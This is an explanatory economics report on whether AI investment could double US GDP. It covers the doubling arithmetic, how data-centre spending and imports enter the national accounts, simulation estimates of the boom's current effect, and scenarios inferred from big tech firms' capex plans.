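# What it would take for AI investment to double GDP

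## What does it mean for GDP to double, and what would have to grow?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. US GDP grows by about 2 percent a year after inflation, a pace that doubles it every 35 years. Some leaders of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry expect AI to double it within five to ten years. Technology firms are spending heavily on data centres, the large halls of computers that run AI models. Capital expenditure, or capex, is a firm's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and machines. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the capex of the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with a forecast of roughly double that for 2026.

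Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the most specific claim in May 2026, when he forecast that the economy would be "probably twice its current size in 5, maybe 6 years". Wachter and Wachter, who quote the remark, read it as a doubling of GDP by 2031 and compare it with growth of 58 percent by 2030 in the most optimistic scenario of their own model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, instead talks about annual growth of something like 10 to 15 percent. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite that figure but consider such growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They also cite Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, advice that Musk endorsed.

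Douglas's phrase doesn't specify how fast GDP would double. Moll and Imas take it to mean a doubling every year, or annual growth of 100 percent. But the plural could also refer to only two doublings. Two doublings in ten years would require annual growth of 14.9 percent, which is the top of Amodei's range.

### Doubling GDP and doubling its growth rate

On September 18, 2026, Musk also guessed that AI would roughly double the growth rate of US GDP, rather than GDP itself, from about 2 percent to about 4 percent in 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4% in 2027* (2026) reproduced the post. Twelve days later Musk gave a lower figure, writing that growth in 2027 would be more than 50 percent higher than in 2026, and so above 3.3 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026).

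These predictions are about how fast the economy grows in a single year. An economy that grows by 4 percent instead of 2 ends the year about 2 percent larger than it would have been. Growth of 4 percent would still be remarkable. The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026) notes that the median projection of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was 2.4 percent for 2027. The same article reports another guess by Musk, that AI could expand the world economy by 20 to 30 percent. This is also far less than a doubling, so it matters which of Musk's forecasts people are repeating.

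Quarterly figures can also confuse readers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, publishes each quarter's growth at an annual rate, meaning how much the economy would grow if it kept up that pace for a year. According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), real GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so output was about 1.1 percent higher than in the quarter before. If 4.3 percent lasted, GDP would double in about 16 years, but single quarters swing widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts rates of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. BEA also revises its figures. It first reported 1.5 percent for the second quarter of 2026 and later raised that to 2.2 percent.

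### The arithmetic of doubling

Growth compounds, because each year's increase applies to an economy that the previous years have already enlarged. If output grows by a constant fraction *g* each year, the doubling time, the number of years it needs to double, is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A common shortcut is to divide 70 by the growth rate in percent. It works well at low rates and gives slightly too short a time at high ones.

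| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 4% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2.0 |
| 7.2% | 10 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 14.9% | 5 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

Small differences in the annual growth rate compound into very large differences in outcome, so Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years, and then working out the growth rate that the answer implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

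Forecasts of growth with AI span a wider range than the table. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) contrasts the investment manager ARK Invest, which finds 7 percent annual growth plausible, with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. On Acemoglu's estimate, the doubling time would fall from 35 years to a little over 33. At the high end, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the historical rate.

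The table assumes that the higher rate starts at once and lasts. If growth speeds up gradually, the later years have to make up for the early ones. For example, suppose the economy grows by 4 percent in 2027, as in the more optimistic of Musk's two September guesses. To be twice its 2026 size in 2031, it would then have to grow by almost 18 percent in each of the four remaining years. With the sixth year that Musk allowed for, it would have to grow by 14 percent in each of the five remaining years.

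Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to its economists' model of the US economy, includes an "extreme" scenario in which growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. GDP in that year is $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, up from a little over $30 trillion today. That is 32 percent more than the economy would produce without AI, but far from double today's output, because nearly all of the acceleration comes after 2027. Three more years at 15 percent would lift GDP to about $68 trillion, so output would pass twice its present level in about 2033. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported a nearly identical figure from Jack Clark of Anthropic, who said US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions. Clark called this forecast outlandish, yet it implies slower growth than Musk's.

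### Output, capital and labour

In this report, doubling GDP means doubling real GDP. The exchange operator CME Group (2024) defines GDP as the total value of the domestically produced goods and services that individuals, businesses, foreigners and governments buy in a given period. Nominal GDP values them at current prices, and real GDP removes the effect of inflation. With real growth of 2 percent a year and inflation of 3 percent, nominal GDP doubles in 14 years, but production rises by only about a third. GDP measures a year's production, so a boom in technology companies' share prices makes their owners wealthier but does not by itself add to GDP.

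Production needs capital and labour. The capital stock is the value of all the buildings, machines, software and other long-lived assets in use at one time, after wear and obsolescence. It changes from year to year by a simple rule:

next year's capital = this year's capital − depreciation + new investment

The last term is capex. Heavy capex can leave a small capital stock if the assets wear out fast, as AI hardware does. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year, because servers and chips last about four years, and that other capital loses 7 percent. On these assumptions, the five big spenders accounted for 3.3 percent of US private investment in 2022 but held only 0.9 percent of the capital.

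*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's scenarios, sets the US capital stock at 3.5 times a year's output, or more than $100 trillion. The five firms' forecast capex for 2026, which Wachter and Wachter report as $755 billion, is less than 1 percent of that, even before subtracting depreciation.

The income from production goes to the people who supply these inputs. Of each dollar the US economy produces, about 60 cents goes to workers and 40 cents to the owners of capital, so the labour share is 0.6 and the capital share 0.4. Some economists use a different split; Wachter and Wachter, for instance, set the capital share at one third.

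Output can also grow when the amounts of capital and labour stay the same, because people find better ways to use them. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of capital and labour. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they calculate how much growth comes from additional capital and labour and attribute the rest to TFP. Measured TFP growth therefore includes the effects of inventions and better management, but also any errors in measuring the inputs.

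### Growth accounting

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into the contributions of capital, labour and TFP:

output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth) + TFP growth

Each input's share of income can serve as its weight because, in a competitive market, an input's price matches the value of what one more unit would add to output. A firm rents machines until the last one adds just as much output as it costs. If machines earn 40 percent of all income at that price, then 1 percent more machines adds about 0.4 percent to output. The same reasoning gives labour a weight of 0.6. Where firms have market power, an input's price can differ from the value it adds, so the weights are only approximate.

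For example, in Korinek and colleagues' economy without AI, capital grows by 2 percent a year, the labour force by 0.33 percent and TFP by 1 percent. Capital contributes 0.8 percentage points of growth (0.4 × 2), and labour contributes only 0.2 points (0.6 × 0.33) because the number of workers barely rises. TFP adds the remaining point, for total growth of 2 percent.

The estimates below of what a doubling would take are this report's own calculations, not published results. They apply the weights of 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour to an economy with a constant number of workers. Adding the percentages is not accurate for so large a change, so the calculations use the multiplied form of the same relation, output = TFP × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6.

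Suppose first that only capital grows. Output doubles when capital^0.4 doubles, which requires 2^(1/0.4) = 5.7 times as much capital. To reach that in five years, the capital stock would have to grow by 41 percent a year. So much more capital is needed because its returns diminish: a second computer helps a worker produce a little more, but a fifth adds hardly anything.

If capital doubles along with output, it contributes a factor of 2^0.4, or 1.32, and TFP must supply the remaining factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. TFP therefore has to rise by about 52 percent. Over five years, that is 8.7 percent a year, compared with 1 percent in the economy without AI. TFP needs to rise by less than output because higher productivity makes new investment worthwhile, and the new capital also raises output. If capital did not grow at all, TFP would have to double.

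Investment alone can raise GDP more when machines can do a larger part of production, so the growth needed to double GDP depends on the capital share. With a share of one third, capital would have to grow eightfold if nothing else grew, or TFP would have to rise by 59 percent if capital doubled along with GDP. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the capital share climbs to 0.55 by 2030. If the share were 0.55 from the start, capital would have to grow to 3.5 times its current level if nothing else grew, or TFP would have to rise by 37 percent if capital doubled.

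The figure of 5.7 also rests on the optimistic assumption that machines can replace workers fairly easily. Economists measure this ease by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, the inputs are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 between different pieces of work. If that value also applied between capital and labour, and machines took over no work that people do now, no amount of capital could double output, which would level off at 1.67 times its starting level.

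### Tasks, and how AI enters the equation

Investment can enlarge the capital stock, but labour is harder to increase. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in step with the economy. Better technology also depends on labour, since people do the research. Forecasts of large growth are based on the idea that AI could remove this limit by doing the work itself.

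To study how that might happen, economists divide jobs into tasks. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and Korinek and colleagues call each performance of it an instance. Under automation, an AI system performs the instance, so capital does what a worker used to do. Under augmentation, a worker still performs it, and AI makes that worker more productive. In Anthropic's example of a nurse's day, AI may chart patients' vital signs by itself and may help the nurse draft discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe a patient. The gain to the economy also depends on diffusion, the share of instances in which people use AI. A system that can review any contract changes little if most law firms don't use it.

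Automation and augmentation both lower the cost of a task, and the saving appears in the growth equation as higher TFP. Automation also moves work, and the income from it, from labour to capital. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculated that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while capital, labour and other productivity grew as they did, essentially all of the growth in private-sector TFP between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Their result depends on a model in which tasks are complements, but it suggests that much of the TFP growth recorded in the accounts has come from machines taking over work. If so, AI would continue an old process, and doubling GDP within five or six years would require that process to run many times faster than before.

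For AI investment to double GDP, it has to leave behind useful capital, meaning computers whose services customers will pay for after construction ends. That capital has to make tasks cheaper across much of the economy. For GDP to double within years, AI would probably also have to replace labour outright, so that output no longer depends on the number of workers, and robots would have to do much of the physical work. Automated research could speed this up by improving the technology faster than human researchers can. Households, firms or foreign investors have to save enough to pay for the machines, and somebody has to buy what the machines produce. Statisticians also have to record the additional output as real GDP, which is what the forecasts predict.

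## How much does AI spending add to GDP today?

Investment affects GDP in two ways. While firms build a data centre, their spending creates demand for builders, electricians and equipment makers, whose output is part of that year's GDP. Once the centre opens, it adds productive capacity, and customers can buy its computing for as long as the machines last. When economists credit AI spending with a share of current growth, they mean the demand effect, which ends when construction does.

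The demand created by building and equipping data centres is far too small to double GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the US spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. If American workers produced all of it and would otherwise have produced nothing, the boom would account for about 2.5 percent of GDP, plus some extra from what those workers spend. Most estimates are much lower, because foreign factories make most of the equipment and many of the workers would have found other jobs.

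### How a data centre enters the national accounts

BEA calculates GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The US national accounts have no separate line for AI. BEA counts a data centre's building as investment in structures, its servers as equipment (under "computers and peripheral equipment"), and its programs as software. The cost of training a new AI model can also count as investment if the developer books it as research and development, as Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*.

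The capex that technology firms report to shareholders is a poor substitute for these categories. It includes land, which GDP excludes because it isn't produced, as well as data centres in other countries and assets that have little to do with AI. Amazon spends more than any other firm, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). Much of the rest was warehouses and delivery operations.

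### One imported server

According to Carpinelli and colleagues, it costs about $4.5 million to deploy a modern server rack, a cabinet holding 72 of the specialised chips that do most AI computing. The rack itself accounts for roughly two thirds of the cost, or $3 million. Suppose a cloud company in Virginia buys one that a factory in Mexico assembled around chips from Taiwan. Investment rises by $3 million because an American firm has bought a long-lived asset. Imports also rise by $3 million, and BEA subtracts them, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged.

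Subtracting imports only corrects the investment figure, which includes everything firms buy, wherever it was made. It doesn't mean that imports shrink the economy. The other $1.5 million pays for land, the building, electrical systems and cooling, and adds to GDP to the extent that American firms do the work.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, so part of the rack's price is income earned in the United States. In principle BEA records that income as an export of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the statistics may miss some of it. If they do, subtracting the full price of the rack takes away too much. Timing can also distort the estimate. If the rack crosses the border in March and sits in a warehouse until April, BEA records a rise in inventories, and total GDP is still unaffected. But an economist who subtracts computer imports and ignores inventories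 will get too low a figure for the first quarter and too high a figure for the second.

Once installed, the same rack produces computing that cloud companies can sell. They charged between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year for the use of one rack, at the prices Carpinelli and colleagues collected. If the final buyer is a household with a chatbot subscription or a customer abroad, the sale adds directly to consumption or exports. If the buyer is an American carmaker, the computing is an intermediate input and counts toward GDP only as part of the value of the cars.

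### The Federal Reserve staff series

Soto, Thieu and Allen, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, apply this accounting to the whole country. They add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment, and then subtract net imports of computers and parts. For each category they calculate, leaving aside a small correction for compounding,

contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP in the previous quarter × real growth at an annual rate

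A category that makes up 1 percent of GDP and grows at an annual rate of 40 percent contributes 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth. If spending stays at a record level, it contributes nothing. Investment keeps adding to growth in this sense only if firms spend more every quarter.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports the results for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Econbrowser, a blog by academic economists, gives an earlier version of the 2026 figure in *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*.

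| Quarter | GDP growth, annual rate | AI spending before imports (points) | Net imports of computers (points) | AI spending after imports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 0.2% | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| Q1 2026, earlier data | 1.6% | not reported | not reported | 0.63 |
| Q1 2026, revised data | 2.1% | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The two figures for early 2026 describe the same quarter, before and after BEA raised its growth estimate from 1.6 to 2.1 percent. The estimated contribution of AI also rose, but its share of growth fell slightly, from 39 to 35 percent, because the rest of the economy had also done better than BEA first thought. The 0.2 percent figure for late 2025 comes from Brown (2026), *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, and may differ from the one available to the Fed economists.

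Soto and colleagues probably subtract too little for imports. Households buy some of the imported computers, which count as consumption, so the economists scale the trade figures down by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If capital goods made up 60 percent of those imports, they would count 60 percent of computer imports. But that share also depends on imports of clothing, toys and machine tools. Most of the recent growth in computer imports is probably servers, which households don't buy.

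Their series stops at the first quarter of 2026. For later quarters, the economist Menzie Chinn has compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) found that the two had roughly cancelled out in recent quarters, except in the second quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that they cancelled out again in the third quarter. BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than it had first estimated. Part of the revision came from AI investment, but AI imports rose too, so the net contribution stayed close to zero.

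These figures don't directly extend the Fed series, because Chinn subtracts semiconductors as well as computers and leaves out data-centre construction. Both choices lower the result.

### Why estimates range from almost nothing to half of growth

Much of the disagreement is about what to include. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, first counts all information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction, and gets 50 percent of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. But information-processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Counting only computers and software lowers the share to 44 percent, and then subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors lowers it to 36 percent. Knightley settles on about a third, since some of the remaining computers and software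 have nothing to do with AI.

Shares of growth also depend on how fast everything else is growing. The best-known figure is Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. Without them, growth would have been 0.1 percent at an annual rate, as Fortune (2025) reported. That calculation did not subtract imports, and it covered a weak half-year, when almost any growing industry would have had a large share. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports, technology investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 fell from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. They put its contribution at 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. GDP grew at 4.3 percent in the third quarter, so technology investment accounted for less than 5 percent of that growth. Its average share over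 the nine months was about 20 percent.

The same economists get a higher figure when they measure what American industries produced instead of what firms invested. Technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40 percent of growth. This measure includes cloud service sales and chip design, which the investment figures leave out. It also includes much ordinary computing work, so it probably overstates AI's contribution.

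All of these are accounting exercises, which show where growth appeared but not how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Firms bought computers before the current boom and would have kept buying some without it. S&P Global allows for this by counting only spending above the 2011 to 2022 trend. It estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percent larger than if spending had followed that trend. The builders, electricity and credit used for data centres could also have been used elsewhere. When Furman published the 92 percent figure, he added that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have let other industries make up roughly half of AI's contribution.

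### Furman's simulation

In November 2026 Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated how much AI spending adds to GDP by running the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without the data-centre boom and comparing the results. The model, FRB/US, has 284 equations that describe how households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets affect one another. Fed staff have used it for forecasts and policy analysis since 1996.

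The simulated boom is spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction above its 2015 to 2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumes that the United States imports 75 percent of it: close to 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and 10 percent of the construction. That leaves American producers with extra sales worth about 0.3 percent of GDP.

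People who earn this money spend some of it, which raises GDP further, while higher interest rates reduce spending elsewhere. Counting both effects, GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the building boom, and the unemployment rate was about 0.1 percentage point lower. If the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom is also counted, GDP was about 0.6 percent higher and the unemployment rate about 0.3 points lower.

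In the Fed staff series, AI spending added about 0.18 percent to GDP in a single quarter, or 0.73 percentage points at an annual rate. It added about 0.2 percent over the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026 combined. That is a lot compared with Furman's 0.3 percent, which covers more than two years. The difference is unsurprising because Soto and colleagues include software and power facilities, count all growth in spending, and assume that none of it displaced other activity.

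Furman also projects that if data-centre spending above trend levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, which it is on track to reach by the end of 2026, GDP will be about 0.45 percent higher at the end of 2028 than without it. If the spending instead keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, the gain will be about 0.7 percent. These figures leave out any productivity benefit from the data centres or from AI. Furman stresses that this is only one model and notes that the true import share could be higher than 75 percent, which would make the effect smaller.

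### Interest rates and full employment

The simulated effect would probably be larger in a depressed economy, where a new data centre can employ electricians who would otherwise be out of work. The US economy in 2026 was already at what the Fed considers full employment, with inflation above the Fed's target, so a new data centre mostly hires electricians away from other building sites. Their wages rise, and so do prices. The Fed responds by raising interest rates, which makes mortgages and business loans more expensive and reduces other investment.

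Some of this seems to have happened. In the third quarter of 2026, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, the fastest since 2020, while housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent, according to the first official estimate (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Furman calculates that private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, spending on commercial and industrial construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 percent after adjusting for costs.

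AI also affects prices directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that higher prices for software and for data-centre inputs such as memory chips had been enough to raise overall inflation.

Some of the decline in construction, however, has causes other than AI. Factory construction fell by 22 percent, the most of any type that Furman lists, but it had been unusually high while the government was subsidising chip plants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Knightley attributes part of the decline in technology construction to the end of that programme. He attributes the weakness of housing to high mortgage rates and the steep rise in house prices after the pandemic.

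### Share prices and consumer spending

In Furman's simulation, about half of the total effect comes from the stock market. Investors expect AI to be profitable, so they have bid up the shares of technology companies. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Households that own shares feel richer and spend more, which economists call a wealth effect.

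How much rising share prices add to consumption depends on how much people spend out of each extra dollar of wealth. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate of 2.7 cents from a study by Bigot and Espic, published by the French central bank. At that rate, rising share prices explain about half of the 2 percent growth in US consumption in 2025. Knightley uses 1.5 cents, because rich households own most of the shares and spend less of what they gain. Household financial assets rose by $33 trillion in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. At 1.5 cents per dollar, that adds about $500 billion of spending, which Knightley spreads over the period to get $144 billion a year, or 0.44 percent of GDP.

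That calculation attributes the entire rise in financial wealth to AI, although share prices usually rise over several years. The economist Byron Gangnes of the University of Hawaiʻi tried to isolate the AI-related gains and estimated that they had added between $255 billion and $509 billion to consumer spending since late 2022. UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports that, without these wealth gains and AI investment, US growth over the past year would have been between half a percentage point and just over one percentage point lower.

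Other estimates of at least one percentage point often include the effect of share prices. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* combines investment and the wealth effect to get more than one percentage point of growth, and describes the wealth effect as more important. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributes about 1.3 points of recent growth to AI-related investment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

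### What would happen if the boom reversed

If technology firms stopped building data centres, investment would fall, but so would imports of servers. Chinn argues that the direct effect on GDP could therefore be close to zero, if investment and imports have similar knock-on effects. The same offset makes the boom's contribution to GDP look small today. In the FRB/US model, a collapse in both data-centre spending and AI share-price gains takes about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Lower interest rates would help housing and other investment to recover.

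Weak share prices could hurt the economy more than the loss of data-centre construction. Chinn estimates that if household wealth stopped growing for a year, GDP growth would fall by about two thirds of a percentage point. A crash would reduce growth further, and could also make banks reluctant to lend and firms afraid to invest. A model based on decades of mostly calmer data may understate these effects. Gangnes thinks a sharp enough fall in share prices could cause a recession, although he does not believe the United States would be in one now without the boom.

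The research firm Capital Economics expects a gentler decline, with AI investment slowing in 2027 and falling in 2028, which would reduce GDP growth, as Ma (2026) reports in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*. The firm considers a US recession unlikely as long as demand for AI services holds up, partly because data centres take years to complete and technology firms have hired few people during the boom. It sees a greater risk for Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

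## What do the investment plans imply about future output?

Building data centres adds less than 1 percent to GDP on most estimates, so a doubling would have to come from what the data centres produce once they open. Nobody can observe that output yet, but firms' spending gives a rough idea of what they expect to earn, because they would not knowingly spend hundreds of billions of dollars on machines that never pay for themselves. Wachter and Wachter used this reasoning to estimate how much AI could add to GDP by 2030. Their three scenarios range from 5 to 58 percent, so even the highest falls well short of a doubling.

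### How much the five largest firms are spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together had capex of about $150 billion in each of 2022 and 2023. It rose to $226 billion in 2024 and has grown even faster since, as the table shows (in billions of dollars).

| Firm | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in the paper | 2026, latest guidance | 2027, estimate in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
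| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | about 70 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | about 800 | 1,090 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports the latest guidance, from October 2026, for every firm except Oracle. The other four firms spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Oracle's financial year runs from June to May. It planned to spend $50 billion in the year to May 2026, and *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026) reports guidance of $90 to $95 billion for the following year. Together, these figures suggest about $70 billion for calendar 2026.

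No firm has published a spending figure for 2027. Wachter and Wachter based their estimate on contracts and leases the firms had already signed. By March 2026, for instance, Microsoft had agreed to $197 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, up from $93 billion nine months earlier. The firms' recent remarks fit the estimate. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms other than Oracle will probably spend a trillion dollars between them, close to Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $985 billion for the same four.

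### From investment to productivity

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector, made up of the five firms, and everything else. Output in each sector depends on its capital and its productivity:

output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

The exponent of one third is the capital share. Productivity in this equation includes the sector's labour and isn't the same as TFP. If productivity doubles while capital stays the same, output rises by only 59 percent. Output doubles once capital has doubled too.

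Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI want a return of 15 percent a year after inflation. With depreciation of 25 percent a year, a dollar of AI capital has to earn 40 cents a year. The first data centres earn more than that, but returns diminish as firms add more, so each firm keeps investing until the next dollar would earn exactly 40 cents a year.

If AI becomes more productive, existing data centres earn more than 40 cents per dollar, so firms build more until the return falls back to that level. In this model, the amount of capital firms want rises in proportion to productivity, so firms that want three times as much AI capital must believe that productivity has tripled. The required return does not affect this comparison because it is the same before and after the change in productivity.

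Capex was flat in 2022 and 2023, so Wachter and Wachter assume that it only replaced capital that had worn out. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 replaced a quarter of the capital stock, the starting stock was 155/0.25 = $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, the firms will have invested 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion.

Let *B* be the factor by which firms want to enlarge their stock. The model assumes that they do it all in the first year, when they also replace $155 billion of worn-out equipment. In the other three years, they only replace a quarter of the larger stock, which costs 155 × *B*. In billions of dollars,

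2,452 = 155 + 620 × (*B* − 1) + 3 × 155 × *B*

and so *B* = 2.69. To justify the spending, AI-sector productivity has to be about 2.7 times what it was before 2024. In terms of TFP, that is a factor of 1.93. As Jessica Wachter told listeners on a call in June, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), the increase should happen by 2030 and applies only to AI capital. Some readers on social media had taken it to mean the whole economy.

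### How firm is the figure of 2.7?

More recent capex figures hardly change the result. The October guidance raises the total by about $45 billion. The paper switches Microsoft and Oracle from financial to calendar years in 2026, which leaves out about $70 billion that they spent in the second half of 2025. With both changes, the factor is 2.8. But the estimate for 2027 makes up more than two fifths of the total. If spending that year only matched the 2026 guidance, the factor would be about 2.5.

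The timing of the investment matters more, because the model puts most of it in 2024, whereas the firms spent least in that year and plan to spend most in 2027. Equipment bought late has had less time to wear out, so the same money leaves a larger stock. Adding each year's capex and subtracting 25 percent for depreciation gives about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the starting stock. In slides for a talk, Wachter and Wachter put the factor between 3.4 and 5.0 if firms catch up late. Counting smaller builders such as xAI and CoreWeave would also raise the factor. But some of the spending may be a bet on future breakthroughs, in which case firms need not believe that productivity has already risen so much.

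The estimate also depends on how long the equipment lasts. About a third of a data centre's cost goes on the building and its power supply, which can last for decades. Wachter and Wachter allow for this and for a chip life of five years, and get an average depreciation rate of 15 percent. At that rate, the starting stock is $1,033 billion and the factor falls from 2.7 to 2.2. They prefer to keep 2.7 because they regard it as a real change in productivity, and this choice raises their GDP estimates. Recalculating the factor seems more consistent, since 2.7 was calculated from a depreciation rate of 25 percent.

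Evidence on how long AI chips last is mixed. Between 2022 and 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all lengthened the period over which they write off servers, to between five and a half and six years, which also raised their reported profits. Amazon also lengthened its period, but in 2025 cut it from six years to five for some servers, citing the pace of AI development. 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of Oracle's earnings call, reports that when contracts for Oracle's chips expired in its most recent quarter, existing or new customers took the chips at prices 20 percent higher than before, and that most of those chips were at least four years old. Those prices are hard to reconcile with chips losing a quarter of their value each year. But computing was scarce at the time, and old chips may lose value quickly once supply catches up.

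### Three scenarios for 2030

In the model, the AI sector produced about 3 percent of US output before 2024. Multiplying the sector's output by 2.7 adds about 5 percent to GDP. Wachter and Wachter call this the moderate scenario, in which the current boom is the only one.

They then allow for another boom of the same size in 2029 and one more in 2030, each with a probability of 50 percent. They didn't estimate this probability. "The best way to model nobody knows is a coin flip," Jessica Wachter explained on the call. There is therefore a 25 percent chance of no further boom, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. The amounts in the table are in trillions of dollars.

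| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI capital | Earnings needed per year | Investment to maintain the capital, per year | AI share of output | GDP added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | – | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.1% | – |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 12.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 38.7% | 58.2% |

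The paper's introduction gives about 40 percentage points of growth for the singularity scenario, but its abstract, results table and conclusion all give 58, which also follows from the equations. Averaged over the three scenarios, AI adds about 26 percent to GDP, but that average depends as much on the assumed coin flips as on the investment data. Investment plans up to 2027 are evidence only about the first boom, and so only about the 5.4 percent gain.

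A gain of that size would still add 0.8 percentage points to growth each year from 2024 to 2030, which Jessica Wachter compares with the information technology boom of the 1990s. With the lower depreciation rate and the recalculated factor of 2.2, the AI shares in the paper imply gains of about 5, 15 and 39 percent. The gain in the moderate scenario barely changes, but the gain in the singularity scenario falls by a third, because that scenario has three booms and any error in the size of a boom compounds.

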